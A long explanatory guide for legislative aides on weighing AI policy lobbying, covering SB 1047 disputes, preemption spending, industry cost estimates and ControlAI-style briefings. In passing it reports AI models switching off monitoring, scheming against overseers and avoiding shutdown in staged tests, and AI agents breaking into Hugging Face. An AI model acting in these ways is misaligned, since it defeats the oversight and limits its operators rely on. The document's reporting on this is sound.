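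Y Combinator, which funds early-stage companies, organised an opposition letter listing more than 140 technology companies as signatories, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned through podcasts, social media and a public question-and-answer page. A petition site, *Open Letter*, collected signatures for a veto and misspelled Wiener's name. People can sign a petition without reading the bill, so the number of signatures shows only how many people object.

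On July 1, Wiener (2024) quoted the two firms' claims and replied to each in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 in a letter with 42 footnotes, many of them to numbered sections of the bill, which makes the letter unusually easy to check. The firm also disclosed its financial interest, investments in nearly 100 AI companies.

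### Jail, small firms and open models

Y Combinator falsely wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". An early draft of the bill did extend the crime of perjury, as the California Legislature's summary noted, because it required developers to certify certain facts under oath. But perjury requires a deliberate lie, as Wiener pointed out, so a developer would not commit it by making a wrong prediction.

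Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a narrower claim on its campaign page, *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, warning that misrepresenting a model's abilities to the new regulator could lead to jail. That was roughly correct for the draft at the time. In its August letter, the firm added that officers would have to swear to guesses about unlikely disasters, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk. This was a fair criticism, and legislators removed the oath. In the version that passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a senior officer signs a statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury.

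Wiener answered the concern about small firms by saying that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz found that the draft also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (giving it further training on new data) with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, whatever the cost. This gap was small at the time, because that much computing was comparable to the entire training of the largest models then in existence. It would have cost about $30 million at the price implied by the bill's main threshold, $100 million for 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But computing gets cheaper, so the clause could have covered smaller firms later. Legislators added a minimum cost of $10 million to the clause.

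The firm then overstated how many startups the bill would cover. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill put its duties on "developers", which covered only those who trained such a model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. A startup that lightly adapted someone else's model would have had no duties under it. The firm also claimed that young companies routinely exceed $100 million in training costs, citing startups that had raised more than that from investors, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. Few of Y Combinator's signatories were likely planning to spend that much.

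The claims about open models, whose weights anyone can download, were the hardest to judge. Y Combinator said the shutdown and testing rules could amount to a ban on them. Wiener replied that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that developers did not need to be able to shut down models that had left their possession. The amendments had not made it quite that clear. *SB 1047* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces the June text. Its definition of a full shutdown included "a covered model", and only the next line, on modified versions and copies, was limited to those "controlled by a developer". Wiener could have answered that the next line covered downloaded copies. Legislators settled the matter by putting the words about control in both lines.

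Another worry about open models survived the amendments. Up to the fine-tuning threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions did not enable a catastrophe. But a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back or watch what people do with them. The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, doubted that any developer could guarantee safety after that much retraining by others. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, from several opposing groups, conceded that the bill would ban no existing open model, but made the reasonable forecast that open models near the frontier would gradually disappear.

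Wiener made mistakes too. He wrote that the state could sue only if a developer skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Under the passed text, the attorney general could also seek penalties for a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the model's computing cost, which came to at least $10 million for a newly trained model. For later violations it was 30 percent. When Y Combinator predicted that companies would leave California, Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business there. Andreessen Horowitz correctly objected that the text did not include this condition. Even the final definition of a developer does not mention California. The firm argued that courts would therefore confine the bill to conduct inside the state, and also that the bill burdened interstate commerce so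 heavily that it was unconstitutional. These arguments are in some tension, since a bill confined to California would probably burden interstate commerce less. No court ever had to rule on them.

Most of the objections that held up were about wording. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers could get an exemption only by vouching for a model before training it, when there was nothing yet to test. The committee agreed and abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have had to meet all the bill's duties. Legislators also replaced the phrase "reasonable assurance", which Andreessen Horowitz had called vague, with "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard. They exempted safety plans and audit reports from public records requests after the firm complained about trade secrets.

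On August 7, Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener with objections to the bill. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that some of the letter's claims were factually inaccurate and that nobody had told him of the concerns before it arrived. A group of House Democrats claimed that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The bill's campaign replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the guidance had come out in July and that the bill did not make it binding. The passed text supports the campaign, because it only required developers to "consider" such guidance.

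According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, Rep. Nancy Pelosi then cited the House Democrats when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited both Pelosi and the House Democrats in its letter. Lovely is a harsh critic of the campaign, but the order of events is easy to check. An aide who received all three documents might have counted them as separate objections, though they largely repeated the same one.

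The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's office called the veto a setback in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

### Preemption and election money

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which became law and relied mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the amendments that gave smaller developers lighter duties and cut the maximum penalty. The introduction to a news interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, which it describes as making companies liable for any harm their models caused. That description repeats the opponents' version of SB 1047, a year after the bill failed.

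By then the industry was arguing less about particular clauses and more about who should regulate. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). In June, Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, defended a provision that a House committee had put in a budget bill to ban enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order that criticised a "patchwork" of 50 state regimes and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Fortune commentary *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) called the order a necessary first step and asked Congress to finish the job.

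The same dispute arose in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had fought SB 1047, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the largest donors. In February the network planned to spend $125 million in 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). It finished the elections with just over $20 million left.

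The other side is Public First, whose nonprofit arm, Public First Action, is tied to one Democratic and one Republican super PAC. It opposes preemption unless Congress sets a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million, half in February and half in July. Some press accounts, including Earle's, describe this as money for a super PAC, but Anthropic (2026) says the nonprofit cannot use it to influence any candidate's election. The money can still pay for policy work, which may include material sent to legislative offices.

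The biggest fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the race, based on election filings: $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general election races. According to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this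 broke disclosure rules.

An aide should know about this money because it affects what members fear, but it has no bearing on whether a particular objection is correct. Both networks have donors with billions of dollars at stake in the rules.

### The argument against acting on early evidence

An opponent who had read SB 1047 carefully could still have made a good case against it. As of 2024, AI had caused no catastrophe. Even the bill's supporters on the Assembly committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, could cause harm on the scale the bill addressed. Andreessen Horowitz argued that building a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack was already a crime, so the law could punish the criminal without regulating the tool.

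Early rules can also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers above a fixed speed, and Andreessen Horowitz noted that those limits would cover today's smartphones. The committee accepted that models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations might prove harmless and that testing them could be pointless within five years, so it let a regulator adjust the computing threshold. The firm objected to that too, calling the threshold arbitrary and shifting.

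Andreessen Horowitz also made the common argument that compliance costs fall hardest on smaller competitors. It added that there were no standard tests of AI safety, so auditors would have little to audit against. If developers respond by publishing fewer open models, customers have less choice and Chinese developers may fill the gap.

Finally, a laboratory test may not predict what a model does for customers. In the invented preprint about the office log, the one model that switched off its monitoring did so only when ordered to finish no matter what. A regulator that blocked the model on that evidence might keep a useful product off the market over behaviour customers would never see. A later section considers how to weigh such experiments.

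The usual reply is that waiting for proof means waiting too long. The Assembly committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argues that AI improves faster than legislatures can act, that new abilities are hard to predict and that models spread quickly. The think tank concluded that regulation after the first serious harm would almost certainly come too late. This is also a forecast, and the reasons given don't justify "almost certainly". But acting too late is a real weakness of criminal law, which punishes people only after the damage is done, and only if the police can catch them.

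The argument about civil liability has a similar weakness. Wiener said that injured people could already sue developers. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts usually limit such claims, and cited a California case about purely financial losses. That case has little relevance to the disasters SB 1047 covers, because the victims of a mass poisoning would have physical injuries and probably no contract with the developer.

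Laboratory tests can also understate a risk, since a short test can miss something that a determined attacker would find in a month. The "no realised harm" argument is also weaker than it was in 2024. Hackers have since used Claude Code in real attacks, and Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, according to Anthropic. Neither was a catastrophe, but opponents who make this argument should now account for both.

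Much of the disagreement is about probabilities that nobody has measured. Suppose a testing law costs developers $200 million a year. If it guards against a disaster costing $500 million, the minimum damage in SB 1047, it must cut the yearly chance of that disaster by 40 percentage points to pay for itself. For a $50 billion disaster, a cut of 0.4 points would be enough. People who expect small disasters and people who expect very large ones can therefore read the same preprint and sensibly reach opposite conclusions about the bill.

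Limited evidence is a better argument against bans and licences than against rules that produce evidence. An opponent who says nobody knows how often models misbehave is giving a reason to require incident reports, unless the reports would cost more than the information is worth. Some opponents argue that they would, and that argument depends on estimates of cost.

### Tracing a $600 billion estimate

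These estimates are unreviewed findings too. In November 2025, when Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*. In it, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion over ten years.

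Most of this, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. Wagener started from Penn Wharton's forecast that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, the most cautious of the four forecasts he listed. On a projected GDP of $44 trillion, that is about $660 billion. The federal government usually collects 17.3 percent of GDP, so it would receive another $114 billion in 2035. The smaller gains in earlier years bring the total to $561 billion.

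The arithmetic is correct, but Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, and Wagener labels the result as GDP "with federal preemption". He compares it with a baseline that has none of the gain, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years while state laws remained in force. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, preemption would bring in about $56 billion. If they held back a hundredth, it would bring in less than $6 billion. Wagener argues that state laws would slow adoption significantly, but he does not estimate by how much. He describes his figure as conservative because he chose the lowest forecast, but that choice matters much less than attributing the whole gain to preemption.

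The other $39 billion is a saving on government contracts. Wagener assumes that preemption would increase AI use at professional services firms by 20 percent. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive, and he multiplies the two to get a 3 percent gain on $1.3 trillion of contracts. That calculation holds only if a fifth of all workers start using AI because of preemption. If 40 percent already use it and their number grows by a fifth, the gain is 1.2 percent and the saving is about $16 billion. Contractors would also have to pass the full saving on to the government.

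The estimate leaves out the benefits of state laws, such as fraud prevented or accidents avoided, and the cost of complying with any federal rules that replaced them. The evidence for a patchwork is that states introduced 1,134 bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA's table lists ten enacted in North Dakota and three in California, so the number of laws is a poor measure of burden. Wagener does not name two laws that conflict. The underlying complaint may still be right, because a company selling the same hiring software in 50 states would prefer one set of rules, and complying with several costs money.

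Other estimates have similar problems. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) calculated for the US Chamber of Commerce that state rules could reduce US employment by up to 713,000 jobs and GDP by $53.7 billion by 2030. They took a think tank's projection that a Colorado law would reduce productivity by 1 percent and applied it to the whole country. That law covers discrimination by algorithms in areas such as hiring, but an aide may see the 713,000 figure in a letter against a frontier safety bill, which would apply to a few very large developers and not to small businesses such as the coffee shops in the Chamber's article.

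The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, put the loss from strict AI rules at $38 billion a year for Florida alone. That is about 70 percent of the Chamber's figure for the whole country, although Florida has only about 6 percent of the national economy. The two estimates model different rules, so both could be right, but quoting them together as if they agreed would be misleading. The American Enterprise Institute is sceptical of regulation, yet its paper *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* also calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". The paper instead asks three chatbots to act as compliance officers, an inventive method that has not had much review either.

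### Checking an objection before passing it on

An aide can start by asking the opponent which clause and which draft the objection refers to. With SB 1047, the answer often changed within weeks. A letter about perjury was partly right in July and out of date by September. The definitions are the best place to start reading, because the disputes over small firms and open models depended on how the bill defined "developer", "covered model" and "full shutdown". Supporters' replies need the same check, as Wiener's remark about doing business in California shows.

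Staff can next check whether the bill covers the people who are complaining. They can ask a startup founder how much the company's largest training run cost and whether it expects to pass the threshold in the next three years. If the company is below the threshold and expects to stay there, the founder may still have a good point about losing access to a larger company's model, but the office should record that as a different objection. Staff can ask a developer that the bill does cover which of the required duties it already performs voluntarily. In 2024, the large laboratories had already promised to do the safety testing that SB 1047 would have required.

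The aide should ask who paid for a cost estimate, which law the economists modelled and which assumption affects the result most. Trade associations put their names on their work, but think tanks often do not have to disclose their donors, so it is worth asking them. An industry-funded estimate can be sound, and a group that supports the bill may have funded the rival one, so it is more useful to get the spreadsheet, halve the main assumption and see how much the estimate changes. If the office wants to use the number, it can put the assumption in the same sentence: "CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates $600 billion, assuming that AI would add nothing to economic growth unless Congress overrode state laws."

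## Judging a briefing by an advocacy group or independent researcher

Advocacy groups that want stricter AI rules usually have no AI product to sell, and they have much less money than AI companies. But a group that campaigns against a danger needs donors, volunteers and legislators to believe in that danger, and it has normally settled on a policy before it asks for a meeting. Independent researchers have fewer ties of this kind, but the person who chooses which of them to invite may be promoting a bill.

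### ControlAI's numbers

ControlAI is the easiest of these groups to study because its staff and allies have described its briefings in detail. García Martínez covered the first 70 or so in May 2025. The sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, brings the total to 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. MPs made up 42 percent, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent. Only 14 of the 140 were with staff alone. Some aides will have sat in on the others, but a British aide may well hear the argument second hand, from a legislator who has already agreed to something.

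In the United States, ControlAI mostly meets staff. It reports on its website that it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025, which could be misread as 100 members. In a 2026 post assessing ControlAI's work on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, lgonza and a co-author give a more exact count of 18 members, plus staff at more than 90 offices, in about nine months. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI in March, also reports more than 90 congressional offices.

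British parliamentarians who support the campaign sign a short, three-paragraph statement. It begins with the 2023 warning by Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chief executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then praises specialised AI and says that superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. More than 100 had signed by February 2026, and 125 by May 5.

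That statement does not call for a ban. García Martínez explains that as parliamentarians came to understand the subject, the group moved on to the case for prohibiting superintelligence, and ControlAI also wants a global prohibition from Congress. The 125 signatures are therefore evidence of support for binding regulation. Some signatories have since called for a prohibition in debates and articles, but others may not want one. An aide who hears that more than 100 British lawmakers back the campaign should ask whether they backed regulation or a prohibition.

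ControlAI has given two sign-up rates. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three lawmakers signed when she put a clear request to them. A year later lgonza's post gave 48.5 percent, which Andrea rounds to one in two. The later rate covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign at the time of the meeting, and it leaves out people who signed by email or before the meeting. These exclusions matter more in 2026, when there were many existing supporters, but they probably do not explain most of the increase. If a third of the first 70 signed, and 48.5 percent of all 160 or so did, about 60 percent of the rest signed.

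Some of that increase probably reflects delay, since a person briefed in early 2025 could have signed that autumn. García Martínez attributes much of the growth to momentum. After the first 40 to 50 signatures, supporters introduced their colleagues, constituents sent more emails, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. So the later rate does not show that the pitch had become more convincing, because some people had already heard good things from a friend before their meeting.

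If 48.5 percent of meetings led to a signature, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, but the campaign had 125. That suggests some 45 supporters signed without a briefing or before it started, unless many meetings included more than one parliamentarian. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten of the signatures to constituents' emails.

The same post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it is among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. The two writers disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and that they gave ControlAI a chance to comment on their draft. They also recommend giving ControlAI more money.

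The data support the claim that ControlAI's campaign was efficient better than the claim that it was fast. About three employees won 125 signatures in 16 months, or some 94 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, averaged about 45 a year. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months with a parliamentary team of three to five. Only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories are MPs. Another 32 sit in the devolved legislatures, and the rest are in the Lords. Friends of the Earth, with 10 to 20 people on parliamentary work, collected 412 MPs' signatures for a climate law in three and a half years, about 118 a year, and Parliament passed the law. Both it and the People's Pledge started with an issue that MPs already knew. Three people getting this far on an unfamiliar subject is impressive. It shows an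 aide that the briefings persuade people, but not that the claims in them are right.

### The pitch, step by step

A typical ControlAI briefing lasts 45 minutes. García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because a campaigner would then have to prove it. Instead, she quotes the 2023 statement and gives the parliamentarian the list of signatories to read. Some are surprised to find Bill Gates there. The warning is genuine, and signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio know far more about AI than anyone in the meeting. But the statement is a single sentence with no probability, date or explanation, and the list leaves out experts who disagree, such as Yann LeCun. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed and went on building more powerful models, so people can evidently agree that the risk is a priority and still disagree about what to do.

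ControlAI worked with the polling company YouGov and found that 79 percent of the British public supported creating an AI regulator and 87 percent supported making developers prove their systems safe before release. Elected officials have good reason to care about public opinion, but these results are not evidence that the danger is real, and few people are likely to tell a pollster that they oppose proof of safety. A legislative office would learn more from polling on how AI ranks against housing or health care, and whether people would still want the safety requirement if it delayed products they use.

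García Martínez also brings press clippings, which parliamentarians often ask to keep. None of the eight headlines she gives as examples is reassuring, and at least one of the articles is an opinion piece, about a "race to human extinction". Another clipping, a Times article about ChatGPT "scheming" to avoid being shut down, covers the same research that she uses as her scientific example later in the briefing. A parliamentarian may therefore count one experiment as two pieces of evidence.

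The next argument is that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety first, as other industries do. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies have to run trials, and regulators certify aircraft before anyone flies in them. García Martínez sets this out as a formal argument and, unlike most lobbyists, names the ways to attack it, which are to deny that AI resembles those industries or that their rules are sensible. The resemblance is probably the weakest point. Engineers know how to calculate the load on a bridge, but there is no agreed test that shows an AI model is safe, as the opponents of SB 1047 pointed out. The analogy also supports testing before release much better than it supports a prohibition, since those industries are regulated rather than banned.

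The only research example the pitch relies on is a 2024 experiment by the testing group Apollo Research, in which AI models schemed against their overseers in staged scenarios. García Martínez recommends a video of the most interesting results that runs under two minutes. That leaves little room for the instructions the models received or the runs in which they behaved well, so the parliamentarian has no way to judge the experiment during the briefing. A later section discusses how much an experiment like this can show.

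This is deliberate, since García Martínez's rule is that a pitch "should not be dense with detail or technical complexity". That is good advice for a campaigner, and trade associations follow it too. But how worried to be about a finding on AI behaviour often depends on technical details, such as the order to finish at any cost in the invented preprint about the office log.

The briefing ends with a request to sign the statement, and usually with a request for introductions to colleagues. One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through to ask what action to take, and she has since brought up the possible actions earlier. This is considerate, but the request can then come before the listener has had much chance to question the evidence. The pitch also leaves out other remedies. Someone who accepted every step of the argument could still prefer mandatory incident reports, or public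 money for safety research, to the regulation in the statement.

García Martínez also tells campaigners to admit when a question is outside their expertise, to be open about how certain they are, and never to change the message to suit a party. An aide can test whether a briefer follows this advice by asking about confidence levels and comparing notes with an office of the other party.

### Volunteers and earlier visits to Congress

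Volunteers use a shorter version of the same pitch. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a single page that a volunteer prepared in 2026, divides a 30-minute meeting into five blocks, including five minutes on who is worried, seven on key concepts, eight on solutions and the last eight on questions and the request. No block is set aside for evidence. The sheet lists six figures under the heading "Key stats to drop", including the 97 percent of Americans who agree that AI needs rules and the 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe estimated by Anthropic's chief executive.

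Neither number is strong evidence. The 97 percent who agree must include people who want one light national standard as well as people who want a ban. The chance of catastrophe is one executive's personal estimate, and nobody has a way to measure it.

The sheet also shows how claims can become stronger when people copy them. García Martínez wrote that some former employees were *willing* to forfeit millions of dollars to speak out. On the sheet, employees "forfeited millions". She called the suspicion that chief executives are hyping AI "a fair concern", but the sheet gives a stock answer dismissing it. Her 140 briefings of British parliamentarians have become "140+ congressional briefings". If someone objects that experts disagree, the suggested reply is that they all accept that the risk exists and differ only on its size, from 10 to 50 percent, and its timing, and that "even the floor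 is 10%". That is wrong, because LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the risk far lower. The volunteer probably made these changes in good faith and in a hurry. An aide who hears a suspiciously neat figure from a visitor can ask for its source and check the original.

PauseAI US, a grassroots group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, brought volunteers from across the country to Washington for a conference in 2026. Its organiser arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 people. The volunteers asked for a global treaty to halt frontier AI and a public statement about extinction risk, and offered a Senate bill on evaluating AI risks as a more moderate option. They argued that China does not want to lose control of AI either, that Cold War rivals reached agreements, and that governments could verify a treaty through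 the supply of chips. When a staff member asked how soon dangerous AI might arrive, one participant cited a set of forecasts. Most of the visitors were constituents, whom an office has reason to meet whatever they know about AI. Their visits are good evidence of what some voters feel strongly about, but a constituent who read about an experiment in a training session is a weaker source on the experiment itself.

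Akash Wasil held about 50 to 70 meetings on AI risk with congressional staff in 2023, before most offices had a position. He found staff curious and open-minded, and many asked whether he had draft legislation. Halfway through, he started bringing a one-page summary and wished he had done so sooner. He thought he had mostly persuaded staff to think more about the subject and give it higher priority. This claim is more believable for being modest, since staff are polite to nearly everyone and the offices that are easiest to visit often have the least say over a bill. Committee chairs largely decide which bills move.

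### Researchers who brief in person

Researchers can answer technical questions that a campaigner cannot, so an office gains a lot by hearing from them directly. It also matters who else is on the panel. In April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", with company executives, academics and policy advocates. SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* reports the worries of eight House members, which included federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornography, AI's energy use, and military models that might refuse to fire. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

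Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security problems. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos alarmed several members, two months before Epoch AI reviewed the evidence for it. The roundtable seems to have produced more worry than information, but the members at least heard a knowledgeable person disagree.

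Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has organised events with less disagreement. On April 29 he held a public panel at the Capitol with American and Chinese scientists. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. A transcript in the newsletter Pekingnology shows that one question for the panel was whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. All four panellists agreed that such warnings were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, and one of them, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, thought the chance was higher. Sanders had invited all four to discuss a threat, so their agreement that it exists adds little. The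 public criticism came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and was about whether to let any other country set the global standard for AI.

Sanders then held a private session for senators of both parties on September 16. According to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026), he wrote to colleagues that Hinton, Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra would have one hour to discuss a recent incident and the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Cotra was one of the outside researchers who investigated. Sanders also pointed to a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic and suggested pausing AI development.

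Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. In 2023, Sen. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, invited all 100 senators to a closed forum that leaned more towards industry. Its guests included Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates alongside civil rights and labour leaders (Fortune, 2023).

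Press reports name the three speakers but do not list the senators who came, and only an outline of what the speakers presented is public. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026), an article in HuffPost's Greek edition, reports that Hinton warned as he left that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits. An AI-written summary at the top of the article adds that he proposed a law requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models, and that Sen. Rand Paul objected because it might harm innovation. The site warns that such summaries may contain errors, so an aide should not quote this one. Three days later, Tegmark told Fox that he thought lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, and he asked for an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

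Sanders was also seeking legislation. On September 3 he had announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and he already backed legislation to pause AI development. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled the bill a week after the briefing, and that it would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI.

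On the day of the briefing, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders about the same events. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), refers to a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" without describing any of them. The coalition concludes that it "should now be clear" that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks, and asks for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations and the preservation of stronger state laws. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, signed the letter.

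Within about three weeks, senators could have heard calls for a pause, a ban, shutdown mechanisms, an approval agency and binding standards, all based partly on events of the same summer. The break-in at Hugging Face is strong evidence that AI agents can do real damage outside a laboratory. It does not help much in choosing among those remedies, so an office has to ask how each would have prevented or shortened the incident.

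A closed session also leaves less to check afterwards. Common Dreams called the Sanders briefing a "hearing", but a hearing normally produces a public record. Two weeks later Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who runs a small research nonprofit, testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) links to the recording and the full written text. Kokotajlo gave, as a guess, about a 50 percent chance that companies would succeed in automating AI research by the end of 2028. Any aide can quote that estimate, ask another forecaster about it and return to it in 2028. Cotra's part of the September 16 session was probably the easiest to check, because METR, a group that tests AI models, had published the Hugging Face investigation on August 26, so an aide who missed the meeting could read it.

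### Criticisms and the replies to them

Someone with 45 minutes and no technical training can sensibly rely on experts if the experts are speaking about their own field, the briefer admits who disagrees, and the claim is the one the experts made. Critics who object that these briefings appeal to authority are right to worry only when one of these conditions isn't met. ControlAI's use of the 2023 statement meets the first. Briefings tend to go wrong on the other two, as when a volunteer turns the experts' disagreement into a minimum of 10 percent, or a briefer presents signatures on a warning as support for a prohibition.

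Critics complain that advocates bring only alarming results, and they are largely right. García Martínez suggests looking out for new studies to keep the examples current, and a study in which models behaved well would make a weak example. Companies and their trade associations are selective too, but they favor reassuring results. An office that hears from both sides may still not see the ordinary results.

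García Martínez treats a public stance as a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a parliamentarian understands the issue. A signature is verifiable, but it may not show understanding, because signatures came faster as colleagues joined and some people apparently signed without a briefing. Co-sponsoring an amendment or speaking in a debate is better evidence, because members have to defend a position in public. In March 2026 an MP who supports ControlAI tabled an amendment, drafted with the group's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, compared with about 46 who had signed the statement.

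Advocates reply that legislators hear mostly from industry. lgonza and the co-author counted 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. At the science and technology department, there were 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. They concede that the comparison is uneven, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and nobody publishes MPs' meetings. The evidence on parliamentarians themselves is that several told García Martínez they often heard from technology companies about AI's benefits. Advocates do have access to American legislators. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, found that both developers and advocacy groups commented on a draft Senate safety bill before its release. Hinton also gave a keynote discussion to a packed ballroom of state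 lawmakers and lobbyists that summer, according to Hendrix (2026), in *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers*.

García Martínez also argues that staff in small offices have no time to find technical papers and work out what they mean. The staffing figures support this, and the briefings clearly reach people whom papers do not. These are good reasons to take the meeting, but the lack of time makes it more important to check the one or two claims the member will repeat.

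### What to ask the briefer

The most revealing question to ask an advocate is what evidence from the past year made them *less* worried. Someone who follows the research closely can name some, such as a newer model that misbehaved less in the same test. An aide can also ask who the claim's best-informed critic is, then email that critic.

If the briefer cites a survey, a signature count or a probability, the aide should ask for the original wording and the date. For signatures, it also helps to know what the signatories were shown and whether the group has since changed its request. For a probability, the aide can ask whether it comes from a model, a survey or one person's judgement. If the briefer brings several articles, the aide can ask how many separate experiments they are based on.

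The office should test the request as it would a company's, by asking which incident or result the measure would have prevented and whether a milder one would have done as well. ControlAI opposes moratoriums on data centres because they do not address extinction risk, so its staff should be able to explain why a prohibition does.

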